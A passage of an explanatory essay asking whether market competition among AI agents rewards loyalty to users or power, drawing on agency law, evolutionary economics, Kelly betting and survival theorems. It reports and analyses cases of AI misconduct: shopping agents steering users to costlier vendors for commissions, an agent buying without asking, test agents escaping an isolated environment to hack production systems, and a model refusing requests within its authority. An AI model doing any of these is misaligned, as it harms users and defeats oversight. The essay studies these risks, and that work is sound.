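# Does competition among AI agents reward loyalty to the people they serve, or power?

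## What it means for competition to select an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that plans and acts over many steps for someone, often with access to that person's money or accounts. For example, an agent can book and pay for a trip, where a chatbot would only suggest an itinerary. Shopping is one of the first areas where ordinary people encounter agents. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) distinguish assistance, in which the software draws up a shortlist and the customer chooses, from delegation, in which the software chooses and the customer only approves the purchase. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which fills carts and makes routine purchases, is a step toward delegation. As agents multiply, some will gain more customers, manage more money and run as more copies than others. Economists have argued since 1950 about which traits this kind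 of competition favours, mostly among firms and investors. The same argument now applies to whether AI agents that serve their users faithfully can compete with agents that don't.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. One vendor sells a suitable model for $350, and another sells the identical model for $300. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe an agent that buys the $350 one, perhaps because the company behind the agent has a deal with that vendor. The user doesn't complain, because the phonograph is suitable and under budget.

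Two hypothetical agents are on the market. Agent A always finds the $300 offer and passes the saving on. Agent B pays $350, and the vendor sends $30 of that back to B's company. The company spends the money on advertising, a lower subscription fee and faster links to sellers' stock, which let B close deals before A can. (Desai and Riedl mention a real AI shopping service, Daydream, that receives a 20% commission.) Whether A or B is more common in five years depends on things the example leaves open, above all whether users ever hear of the $300 offer and how much growth B's company can buy with $30.

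### Principals, loyalty and power

The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The term comes from the law of agency. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, agency is a fiduciary relationship, one of trust with stricter duties than an ordinary contract. It arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software can't agree to anything in this sense, so an AI agent is not a legal agent. Economists use "agency" more loosely to cover any delegation of discretion, as *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) explains. They would count a garage mechanic as an agent, but a lawyer would not. The looser sense fits AI agents well enough.

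*Loyalty* means acting for the principal's interests when this requires the agent or a rival principal to give something up. Without that sacrifice, the agent's choice doesn't show whether it is loyal. For example, it might buy from the cheapest vendor only because that vendor also pays the commission. When the agent is software, loyalty usually reduces the revenue of the company behind it or the agent's own chances of growth.

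The legal duty of loyalty has the same core. An agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, and the American Law Institute lists specific prohibitions: the agent may not take side benefits from third parties, act for the other side of the deal, or use the principal's property or secrets for its own ends. The principal can waive these prohibitions only for specific acts or types of transaction, and only after the agent has disclosed the material facts. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that Congress should place the duty on the developers and deployers of consumer agents, because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages with. They doubt that courts would impose the duty on their own.

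An agent can follow every instruction and still be disloyal. DeMott separates duties of loyalty from duties of performance, which include staying within one's authority and taking proper care. In one of DeMott's examples, a racehorse's owner hires a jockey for $500, and a gambler who has bet on the horse secretly promises the jockey $5,000 for a win. The horse wins. The jockey has disobeyed no instruction and the owner has a winning horse, yet the jockey has breached the duty of loyalty because the side payment can bias how the jockey interprets the owner's instructions. For example, the owner may have wanted a win that left the horse fit for its next race.

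Loyalty also differs from honesty, since a negotiating agent can serve its user by bluffing a seller, and an agent can openly disclose its commission yet still steer the user to the more expensive vendor. It differs from skill as well. Desai and Riedl describe a newspaper reporter's trial of Operator, an OpenAI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking first, although OpenAI had designed it to ask. That looks like a failure of obedience and skill rather than loyalty, since the story mentions no commission. But a receipt for $350 looks the same whether the agent took a payment or merely missed the cheaper shop, and this problem will affect nearly all the evidence from real markets.

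Lawmakers have begun to write these distinctions into legislation. A June 2026 draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) would forbid consumer agents from benefiting themselves to the user's detriment, and separately require them to follow the user's directions and act with ordinary care and skill. Warner introduced the bill, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending before a Senate committee. These duties can conflict. In a test of 47 scenarios, the Loyal Agents project found a model that was so cautious about exceeding its authority that it failed users by refusing requests well within it.

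Whether an agent is loyal also depends on who its principal is. A developer trains the model, a second company may deploy it, and a user gives it tasks, and these parties may want different things. OpenAI's published specification for its models, in the February 2025 version that Desai and Riedl discuss, ranked the user's instructions below those of the platform and of the developer building on it. In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant of a shop called Acme for a competitor's product, and the approved reply steers the user back to Acme's. Desai and Riedl observe that such an agent would legally be the shop's, not the user's. Sometimes an agent cannot be loyal to everyone it serves. DeMott cites an English case in which one firm of solicitors acted for both the seller and the buyer of a building site. The buyer had recently left prison after a fraud conviction. The firm could not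 tell the seller this without betraying the buyer, but its silence betrayed the seller. In the contest between agents A and B, and usually below, loyalty means loyalty to the user.

*Power* means control over money, computing, copies or influence, whether or not the principal gains from it. It differs from capability, which is the range of tasks an agent can do well. A brilliant model that one researcher runs offline has almost no power, while a mediocre shopping bot with the card details of ten million households has a lot. But capability can quickly turn into power. In July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent can also gain power while being loyal, as when an investment agent doubles its client's fund at the client's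 request.

### What selection requires

*Selection* happens when people, firms or machines keep, copy or fund some agents more than others because of a heritable difference between them. It needs variation (some agents take commissions and others don't), heredity (an agent's copies or successors tend to behave as it did) and differential propagation (the trait affects how many copies or how much money the agent ends up with). In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) found counterparts for all three in business, comparing innovation to mutation, imitation to heredity, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms imitate each other imperfectly, because they can see a competitor's prices but not always why those prices worked. Software can be copied far more exactly, since two copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) are identical.

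Selection can act on the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deploying company gives the model), the deploying firm, or a managed fund, whose strategy may stay fixed while its capital grows. The unit matters because loyalty may vary at one and not at another. If every shopping service runs the same model, and the services differ only in a line of the prompt about preferred vendors, competition can spread or eliminate that line without changing the model. Competition also cannot select what nobody offers, so a market in which every agent takes commissions cannot select a loyal one. Blume and Easley (2007) make the same point about firms in *Market Competition and Selection*, noting that if no firm maximises profit, no profit-maximiser can win.

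A little arithmetic shows how much an advantage is worth. Let loyal agents multiply by a factor $g_L$ each year and disloyal ones by $g_D$, and let $R_0$ be the starting ratio of disloyal to loyal agents. After $t$ years the ratio is

$$R_t = R_0 \left(\frac{g_D}{g_L}\right)^t.$$

If loyal and disloyal agents start in equal numbers, with $g_L = 1.05$ and $g_D = 1.10$, the disloyal agents make up about 56% of the total after five years and 91% after fifty. So a modest edge may have little effect over the five years of the phonograph question but still determine which kind predominates in the long run, provided the edge lasts. The factors that determine $g$ depend on how agents spread, which can happen in at least three ways.

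In *selection by customers*, agents spread because people choose to hire or keep them, so $g$ depends on what customers value and can perceive. Agent A should do well among users who compare prices. But a user who delegates may never see the options the agent passed over, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, and B's users do see a lower subscription fee. Selection by customers can therefore work against the loyal agent when conflicts of interest are concealed.

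In *selection by wealth*, an agent gains influence because the capital it manages grows faster than other agents' capital, even if no one prefers that agent. For example, two agents might both earn 10% a year on the capital they manage, but one pays half its gains to its principal while the other reinvests everything. Their capital grows by 5% and 10% a year, as in the figures above, although they are equally skilled and no client has switched. *Payout* is the part of the gains an agent hands over, and *retention* is the part it keeps. High retention isn't disloyal in itself, since a principal may want the money reinvested, but selection by wealth favours it whether or not the principal wants it. Blume and Easley trace the same mechanism in older work on firms that finance their growth from retained earnings.

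*Selection by copying* means that agents spread because something replicates them without a person choosing each copy. Companies already build systems in which one agent directs others; Genasci Smith and colleagues cite Uber, where a supervisor agent manages specialised subagents. Suppose such a supervisor also decided which purchasing agents to launch, based on how many deals they completed. It would launch B more often than A, regardless of the user's satisfaction or anyone's return on capital. Scenarios in which people breed AI systems as they breed dogs differ from those in which AI systems evolve in an open ecosystem largely in how much of the copying people still control.

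Which of two agents wins can therefore depend on the channel. Agent A could win among attentive customers but lose under a supervisor that judges agents by how many deals they make.

### Where the argument began

Alchian argued against the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. In his view, managers cannot use profit maximisation as a guide to action under uncertainty, because each possible action has a range of outcomes, the ranges overlap, and nobody can tell beforehand which action will turn out best. Economists can still make predictions, he argued, because the market selects firms by their results, regardless of their motives or reasoning: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear."

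Suppose thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be driving, even though none of them planned a route. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, a different set of travellers keeps going, though none of them has changed course. Commission income plays the same role for agent B as gasoline does for the travellers. Because the commission pays for growth, B can displace loyal rivals even if nobody at its company intends it and the software has no drive toward power.

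Alchian attached two qualifications that later users of the argument often dropped. First, success is relative to actual competitors, so the fastest runner wins even if everyone in the race is loafing. Second, luck can look like merit for a very long time. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is tied with the other player. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A business's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of merit unless we know how many businesses started, and the same is true of a trading agent's good record.

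Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he argued that natural selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis that firms maximise profit, because the hypothesis sums up the conditions for survival. On this view, surviving firms behave as if they had maximised profit, whatever their managers intended. This reasoning underlies the *market selection hypothesis*, the claim that competition drives out firms that do not maximise profit, or traders with inaccurate beliefs.

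According to the HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Edith Penrose challenged Alchian's argument in 1952, before Friedman's paper appeared. She objected that competition itself presupposes people who seek profit, and Alchian replied that competition selects firms by realised profit, not intended profit. Israel Kirzner's 1962 objection looks more damaging. He argued that prices result from what all firms do, including the badly run ones, so the "wrong" firms may go on making money. Blume and Easley showed in a 2002 model that this can happen. As capital moves between firms, prices change, which changes how profitable firms are relative to each other, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Blume and Easley also report a finding by Dutta and Radner (1999) that bears directly on loyalty, which is that the policy that pays a firm's owners best is not the one that keeps the firm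 alive longest.

### What the evidence can show

Theorems of this kind establish which trait wins under stated assumptions, and a small change in those assumptions often reverses the result. They can't establish whether a market for AI agents meets the assumptions, which requires evidence from markets. The records of human brokers, fund managers and firms span decades and involve real money, but human agents fear lawsuits and disgrace, and Desai and Riedl note that software does not register penalties in that way. If disloyal people lose out mainly because of such fears, their record is a poor guide to how disloyal software would fare.

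Experiments with populations of language-model agents come closer to the subject. A researcher can change one trait, hold the rest fixed and run the market many times, which helps separate the trait's effect from the luck that Borel's coin-tossers illustrate. But the market is artificial, and the researcher wrote its rules for paying and copying agents. Some agents already trade for real people in real markets, but their history is short, and a transaction log that shows an agent paid $350 for a phonograph seldom shows why it didn't pay $300.

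## Theory: when appetite for risk decides which investor grows rich

Selection by wealth is easiest to follow among investors who reinvest everything, because one can then outgrow another only by investing differently. How people invest depends on their beliefs and on how much risk they accept, but early writers on market selection focused mainly on beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, quote the economist Paul Cootner, who argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and pull prices towards the truth. But over repeated bets, a good forecaster who bets too boldly can end up far poorer than a worse but more cautious one.

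### The Kelly rule

The standard analysis of how much to bet comes from a paper on communication channels, Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over an unreliable wire and can still bet on the games at even money. Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time. Each dollar staked then returns $1.20 on average, so the gambler maximises expected wealth by staking everything on every game. After ten games, each starting dollar has become $6.19 on average. But the gambler has a 0.6% chance of turning that dollar into $1,024 and a 99.4% chance of losing it, and is certain to go broke if they continue indefinitely.

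Kelly's alternative is to stake a fixed fraction $f$ of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, so after $W$ wins and $L$ losses a starting sum $V_0$ has become

$$V = V_0\,(1+f)^W(1-f)^L.$$

Over many bets, the proportion of wins settles at the true chance of winning, $q$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of bets gives the long-run growth rate per bet:

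$$G(f) = q\ln(1+f) + (1-q)\ln(1-f).$$

The long-run growth rate is highest at $f = 2q-1$, which is 20% when $q = 0.6$. Wealth then grows by about 2% per bet. A gambler who stakes 40% has higher expected wealth but a slightly negative growth rate, so their money eventually dwindles away. Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes the growth-maximising fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

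The same reasoning covers investments with several possible outcomes. Suppose that one of several states of the world occurs each round, and that investors can buy a claim on each state that pays $1 if it occurs. Let $p_s$ be the true chance of state $s$, $m_s$ the price of the claim, and $a_s$ the share of wealth that an investor spends on it. If state $s$ occurs, the investor's wealth is multiplied by $a_s/m_s$, so the growth rate is

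$$G(a) = \sum_s p_s \ln a_s - \sum_s p_s \ln m_s.$$

The investor's choices affect only the first sum, which is largest when $a_s = p_s$. The *Kelly rule* is therefore to divide wealth among the states in proportion to their true probabilities. Kelly remarked that such a gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!", though this holds only if the bookmaker takes no cut. The baseball gambler follows the same rule, because staking 20 cents of each dollar and keeping the rest is equivalent to putting 60 cents on the wire being right and 40 cents on it being wrong.

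### Relative entropy and the race between two investors

An investor whose portfolio differs from the true probabilities gives up some growth. The amount is the *relative entropy* between them,

$$D(p\,\|\,a) = \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{a_s},$$

which is zero if the portfolio matches the probabilities and positive otherwise. It works as a measure of distance, although it isn't symmetric like an ordinary one. Subtracting the growth rates of two investors who face the same prices, the price terms cancel and leave

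$$G(b) - G(a) = D(p\,\|\,a) - D(p\,\|\,b).$$

So the wealth of the investor closer to the true probabilities grows faster, by exactly the difference between the two investors' distances from those probabilities.

For example, suppose state 1 has a 60% chance of occurring and state 2 has a 40% chance. A bold investor knows this and puts 80% of their wealth on state 1. A misinformed investor thinks state 1 has a 55% chance and puts 55% of their wealth on it. A cautious optimist overestimates the chance of state 1 at 69% but dislikes risk enough to put only 60% of their wealth on it.

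| Investor | Believed chance of state 1 | Share of wealth on state 1 | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 80% | 0.105 |
| Misinformed | 55% | 55% | 0.005 |
| Cautious optimist | 69% | 60% | 0 |

The misinformed investor's log wealth grows faster than the bold investor's by about 0.10 per round on average. If they start with equal wealth, the misinformed investor is typically about 20,000 times richer after 100 rounds, even though the bold investor does better in most individual rounds. When state 1 occurs, the misinformed investor's wealth relative to the bold investor's is multiplied by 0.55/0.80, or about 0.69. State 2 occurs less often, but it multiplies the ratio by 0.45/0.20, or 2.25, which more than offsets the losses. The bold investor has a 38% chance of being ahead after ten rounds and about a 4% chance after 100.

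The bold investor need not be making a mistake. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is higher for more cautious people. It equals 1 for someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, as the Kelly rule does. By Blume and Easley's formula, if both claims cost the same, an investor who knows the true odds and has a coefficient of about 0.3 will choose the 80% portfolio. The cautious optimist has a coefficient of 2, and this caution happens to cancel out the optimism.

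Blume and Easley proved the general result in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) for a market in which investors' own trades set prices. If everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, and one investor's portfolio rule yields a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than any other, that investor comes to *dominate*, meaning that their share of all wealth rises to one. The others *vanish*, as their shares fall to zero. Accurate beliefs are neither sufficient nor necessary for survival. The bold investor has accurate beliefs and still vanishes, while the misinformed investor wins if the bold one is the only rival, and the cautious optimist beats them both. Blume and Easley add that investors with rational rules can even lose to investors whose rules no rational person would adopt.

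Selection doesn't necessarily make prices accurate, either. If the bold and misinformed investors are the only ones in the market and have equal wealth, the claim on state 1 costs 67.5 cents, the average of their portfolio shares. As the misinformed investor takes over, the price falls to 55 cents, although the claim is worth 60. Only an investor with a better portfolio could correct the price, and the correction would be slow. A Kelly investor would need about 136 rounds to double their wealth relative to the misinformed investor's.

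These results assume a separate claim for every state, which real markets don't offer. Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability of Portfolio Rules in Incomplete Markets*, studied markets with fewer assets, where prices no longer cancel and no rule is best against all opponents. They found that exactly one rule, once it has taken over a market, can resist any newcomer that starts with a little money. This rule, a relative of the Kelly rule, divides wealth among assets in proportion to their expected share of total payoffs. Textbook portfolio selection, which trades off average return against variance, cannot resist every such newcomer. But an investor who buys the whole market survives without knowing any probabilities, because this strategy always imitates the winner.

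### Investors who underestimate risk

Misjudging risk can even be an advantage. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models "noise traders" who misjudge how variable returns are. Those who underestimate the variance take more risk than rational investors with similar risk aversion, and can earn higher expected returns. In the model, such traders can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one, although they take excessive risk and also consume more.

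This is possible because most people take less risk than the Kelly rule prescribes. Suppose stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%. By a textbook approximation, an investor with a risk-aversion coefficient of 4 puts 25% of their wealth into stocks, which adds about 0.9 points a year to the long-run growth of that wealth. An equally risk-averse investor who thinks the variance is half its true value puts in 50% and gains 1.5 points. Growth peaks at 2 points, when an investor puts everything into stocks, so the error moves the second investor closer to the Kelly portfolio. A large enough error would overshoot it, and an investor who borrows to put 200% of their wealth into stocks gains no long-run growth over the safe asset.

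De Long and colleagues assumed that the noise traders do not move prices. Blume and Easley object that such traders aren't really trading with the rational investors. If noise traders came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistaken beliefs, and rational investors might profit from that.

In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) modelled a market in which prices respond to trading. If everyone maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, the rational trader already holds the fastest-growing portfolio, so a trader with wrong beliefs never survives. If traders are more cautious than that, irrational ones can survive under some conditions. They also found that traders whose share of wealth is vanishing can keep influencing prices. In one example, a pessimist expects dividends to shrink by about 1% a year when they tend to grow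 by 12%. A quarter of the way through this economy's life, the rational trader almost certainly holds nearly all the wealth. Yet over a wide range of conditions, stock returns are about five times as volatile as they would be without the pessimist. This is because the pessimist has bet on disasters so unlikely that even a little money strongly affects the price of insuring against them. So even a shrinking group of badly mistaken trading agents could disturb a market for a long time.

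### Shared and independent risks

So far this section has considered each investor separately. When many individuals follow the same strategy, it also matters whether they win and lose together. Biologists studied this problem first, and the economist Arthur Robson brought it into the theory of choice. His paper *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996) showed that in a changing environment, natural selection favours types that are less averse to risks that individuals face separately than to risks that strike everyone at once.

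Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives a simple example. Safe animals always leave five offspring, while risky ones leave either one or nine, with equal chances. If each risky animal has its own coin toss, a large population of them averages about five offspring each, and neither type gains on the other. If a single toss decides the outcome for all the risky animals, their numbers multiply by nine in good years and stay level in bad ones. Over ten years with five of each, they multiply by about 59,000, while the safe type multiplies by almost 10 million. The expected *number* of animals is the same for both types, but the expected *share* of the population is higher for the safe type. In general, selection favours the type with the largest value of

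$$\sum_s p_s \ln r(s),$$

where $r(s)$ is the average number of offspring per individual when the shared environment is in state $s$. Independent risks disappear into the average $r(s)$, while shared risks remain outside it and incur the logarithm's penalty for variability.

Now consider 1,000 copies of a trading agent. In each round, every copy stakes all its money on a bet that pays three times the stake or nothing, with equal chances. Copies that lose are eliminated, and each copy that wins uses the money to fund three copies, including itself, each with the original stake.

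If the outcomes are independent, about half the copies win each round and the population grows by about 50% a round, reaching roughly 58,000 copies after ten rounds. A line descended from a single copy has a 62% chance of eventually dying out, but the chance that all 1,000 lines die out is negligible. A group that stakes only a quarter of its money each time would grow by 12.5% a round and be outnumbered about 18 to one after ten rounds.

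If one outcome decides every copy's bet, the whole population either triples or disappears each round, and it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten rounds. The expected number of copies is still about 58,000, because the population reaches 59 million if it survives. The careful group does much better here. It follows the Kelly rule for this bet, and five wins and five losses leave it 80% larger than it started.

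Copies of one AI model are likely to be closer to the second case whenever they trade in the same market. They have the same weights and often the same prompt, so similar information will lead them to similar bets, and any flaw in the model's reasoning will affect every copy. Copies that run unrelated errands for different users face risks that are more independent, though a security hole could still disable them all at once. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, by the economists Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes, separates two kinds of shared risk that this comparison treats as one: changing conditions that alter birth and death rates, and disasters that suddenly reduce the population. They found that the two enter the evolutionary criterion as separate terms. For AI agents, a slow year for sales would resemble the changing conditions, and a recall of the model would resemble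 a disaster.

Populations can also hedge shared risks by varying their behaviour. In an example from Brennan and Lo (2011), *The Origin of Behavior*, one action yields three offspring in good seasons, which occur 60% of the time, and none in bad seasons, while a second action does the reverse. If everyone faces the same season, a population that always takes the first action dies out in the first bad season. The type that grows fastest takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 40%, which is the Kelly rule applied to individuals instead of dollars. If each individual has its own season, the type that always takes the first action grows fastest. Brennan and Lo calculate that after 50 generations it would be about 3,325 times as numerous as the 60/40 type would be under shared seasons.

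If each copy in these examples manages one person's savings, neither kind of selection serves a user who wants the best chance of success. Under independent risks, copying favours the agent that stakes everything, even though half of its users are ruined every round. Under shared risks, copying favours a model that takes the less promising action for 40% of users, because this keeps the model's line from dying out.

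### Kelly bettors against expected-value maximisers

People have long disputed which of these strategies ends up with the most money. Defenders of the Kelly rule point out that it almost surely wins in the long run. Their opponents reply that staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, averaged over all the ways the bets could turn out, after any given number of bets. Both claims are theorems, and they conflict only because the first describes what happens as the number of bets grows without limit, while the second describes the average over an unlimited number of bettors.

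Suppose 10,000 gamblers stake everything they have each round and another 10,000 follow the Kelly rule. Each starts with $1 and bets separately at even money with a 60% chance of winning. After ten rounds, about 60 of the all-in gamblers are left, but together they hold about $62,000, against $15,000 for the whole Kelly group. After 18 rounds, about one all-in gambler is expected to remain. After 40, the chance that even one remains is about 1 in 75,000, so the Kelly group almost certainly has all the money. Even a hundred million all-in gamblers would last only about twice as long as 10,000.

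Blume and Easley make the same criticism of De Long and colleagues, who argued that bad luck threatens each noise trader but not noise traders as a group. That conclusion depends on letting the number of traders go to infinity before letting time run. "Infinities do not exist in real economies," Blume and Easley write, and in their coin-betting model a fixed group of noise traders, whatever its size, eventually loses its share of the wealth.

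Their criticism is convincing for a fixed set of traders. It doesn't apply to the copying agents, because the winners' money keeps funding new copies that make their own bets, so the number of independent bettors grows with the wealth. An all-in strategy can then keep its lead indefinitely. For AI agents, which side is right therefore depends on whether gains stay in one account or fund copies that face different risks.

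Kelly recognized that the rule has limits. If the game stops after a known number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with going broke. Kelly also imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. An AI agent that hands over all its winnings each week and starts again with a fixed budget is in the same position. The case for the Kelly rule depends on compounding, so it does not apply to such an agent.

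### Saving, prices and principals

Most of these results assume that investors save at the same rate. This is a strong assumption, because small differences in saving can outweigh large differences in skill. If the misinformed investor paid out 10% of their wealth each round while the bold one reinvested everything, the bold investor would slowly pull ahead despite a far worse portfolio. In *Dreamtime Finance*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that funds that follow near-Kelly rules and reinvest most of their gains will eventually dominate financial prices unless the world coordinates to block them. Hanson suggests that many funds already invest in roughly this way, so the main barrier is a limited ability or willingness to keep what they earn. In later models, where investors choose how much to save, appetite for risk can have no effect on survival.

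Kelly's gambler can bet any amount without shifting the odds, and the copied agents can triple their money however many of them place the same bet. In a real market, thousands of copies buying the same asset would bid up its price and reduce their own returns, so a strategy that is profitable for a few copies may stop being profitable once it spreads. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, prices do respond to demand, but the result is about whichever rule has the highest growth rate. In markets that don't offer a claim on every possible outcome, which rule that is can change as wealth moves between investors.

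In these models investors manage their own money, so there is no principal who could withdraw it, complain or hire someone else. Suppose instead that the cautious investor with a coefficient of 4 lets an AI agent divide the money between stocks and the safe asset. A loyal agent would put 25% into stocks, as the client wishes, and add about 0.9 points a year to the fund's growth. An agent that ignored the client and put everything into stocks would add 2 points. If clients never leave or withdraw money, selection by wealth favours the agent that exposes its client to four times as much risk as the client wanted.

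## Theory: when accuracy and patience decide who survives

The bold investor in the previous section knew the true odds and still lost almost everything to a rival who had them wrong. That result depends on everyone saving the same fraction of their wealth. If investors choose how much to save, and can bet on every possible outcome, the bold investor wins.

### How saving rescues the bold investor

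The bold investor knows that state 1 has a 60% chance and has a risk aversion of about 0.3, while the misinformed one puts the chance at 55%. Suppose both value consumption one round from now at 95% of consumption today. This percentage is their *discount factor*, and a higher one means more patience. Suppose too that the misinformed investor already has nearly all the money, so their beliefs set the prices and a claim on state 1 costs 55% as much as a pair of claims, one on each state.

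The bold investor sees that the claim on state 1 is cheap and puts about 71% of their savings into it. This is more than the Kelly rule's 60%, and it lowers their growth by about 2.1% per round relative to the misinformed investor. But the low price also encourages the bold investor to save more. They save about 98.7% of their wealth each round, while the misinformed investor saves 95% and consumes the rest. The extra saving adds about 3.8% to their growth per round, so they gain on the misinformed investor by about 1.7% per round. As the bold investor grows richer, the price of the claim rises towards its fair value. At fair prices, no one who dislikes risk even slightly wants to gamble, so the bold investor ends up splitting their savings 60/40, as the Kelly rule prescribes.

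Markets are *complete* when traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome at every date, which lets them make any bet and move money between any two dates. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if all traders in such a market are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley extended this in 2006 to any economy with complete markets and bounded total wealth. In these economies, survival depends only on traders' beliefs and discount factors, which measure their patience, and not on their attitudes to risk.

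The change reverses the ranking of the three investors from the previous section. If they choose how much to save and are equally patient, the one whose beliefs are closest to the true probabilities wins, rather than the one whose portfolio is closest to them.

| Investor | Believed chance of state 1 | Relative entropy of portfolio | Relative entropy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 0.105 | 0 |
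| Misinformed | 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Cautious optimist | 69% | 0 | 0.018 |

### The argument from marginal utility

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) give a short proof based on marginal utility, the satisfaction a person gets from a little extra consumption. Marginal utility is high when the person consumes little and falls as they consume more.

Let $h$ be one possible history of states up to date $t$, and let $\pi(h)$ be the price today of a unit of consumption at date $t$ if $h$ happens. Trader $i$ has discount factor $\beta_i$, assigns probability $p_i(h)$ to the history and plans to consume $c_i(h)$ if it happens. A trader who plans well buys consumption for each history until the last dollar spent there adds as much expected satisfaction as the last dollar spent anywhere else. This means that

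$$\beta_i^t\, p_i(h)\, u_i'(c_i(h)) = \lambda_i\, \pi(h),$$

where $u_i'$ is marginal utility and $\lambda_i$ is the value of an extra dollar to trader $i$. Trader $j$ faces the same prices, so dividing one trader's condition by the other's removes them:

$$\frac{u_i'(c_i)}{u_j'(c_j)} = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_j}\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\beta_i}\right)^t \frac{p_j(h)}{p_i(h)}.$$

The right-hand side tends to grow if trader $j$ is more patient, or assigned a higher probability to what actually happened. Over a long history, each state occurs about as often as its true probability implies. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ then gives

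$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{u_i'(c_i)}{u_j'(c_j)} \to s_j - s_i, \qquad s_i = \ln\beta_i - D(p\,\|\,p_i).$$

The number $s_i$ is trader $i$'s *survival index*, and $D$ is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's beliefs.

Suppose trader $j$ has the higher index. The ratio of $i$'s marginal utility to $j$'s then grows without limit. Trader $j$ can never consume more than the economy's total output, which is bounded, so $j$'s marginal utility cannot fall to zero. Trader $i$'s marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if $i$'s consumption shrinks to zero. Attitude to risk determines how sharply consumption falls for a given rise in marginal utility, so it affects how fast $i$'s consumption shrinks to zero but not whether it does.

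Patience and accuracy can substitute for each other. If state 1 has a 60% chance, a trader who believes the chance is 53% but has a discount factor of 0.96 has a slightly higher index than a trader who knows the true chance but has a discount factor of 0.95. The more patient trader ends up with all the wealth, and the claim on state 1 then trades for 53 cents when it is worth 60.

### Growing economies

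The proof fails if the economy grows without limit, because a trader who grows rich along with it does reach a marginal utility close to zero. How fast this happens depends on the trader's risk aversion, which therefore matters again. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, proved that in such an economy an investor survives if and only if they have the lowest survival index. The index can be written as

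$$I_i = \rho_i + \gamma_i\, g + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^2.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the annual discount rate, which is higher for less patient people, $\gamma_i$ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and $g$ is the economy's long-run growth rate (average growth minus half the variance of growth). The belief error $\delta_i$ is the mistake in the trader's growth forecast divided by the volatility of growth. Lower scores are better here, the reverse of the bounded economy.

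The same condition on marginal utility explains the formula. A trader's index is roughly the rate of return they require to keep their consumption growing as fast as the economy. The trader with the lowest index sets the market's rate. Everyone else finds that rate too low to justify waiting, so they consume more now and fall behind.

Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and two traders have the same discount rate, so it doesn't affect the comparison. An accurate trader with a risk aversion of 3 scores 0.06. A trader with a risk aversion of 2 and a belief error of 0.1 scores 0.045, of which 0.04 comes from risk aversion and 0.005 from the error. The second trader outlives the accurate one because the lower score wins. If growth has a volatility of 3 percentage points a year, an error of 0.1 means expecting growth of 2.3% instead of 2%.

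"Risk aversion" is a misleading name for $\gamma$ in the index because, as Blume and Easley point out, the same analysis would apply in an economy without any risk. A reluctance to let consumption vary over time hurts the accurate trader, because someone who expects to be richer later and wants steady consumption sees little reason to save now. If the economy instead shrank by 2% a year, the accurate trader would win.

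Accurate beliefs also need not be well reasoned. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2011) studies traders who use a public signal to estimate growth and may misjudge how informative it is. A trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as pure noise can outlive one who trusts it far too much.

### How long selection takes

Yan's calibrations showed that selection against inaccurate investors is "excessively slow". A formula from Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, shows why. If two traders have the same preferences and one of them is accurate, the other's consumption falls relative to the accurate trader's at a long-run rate of

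$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma}$$

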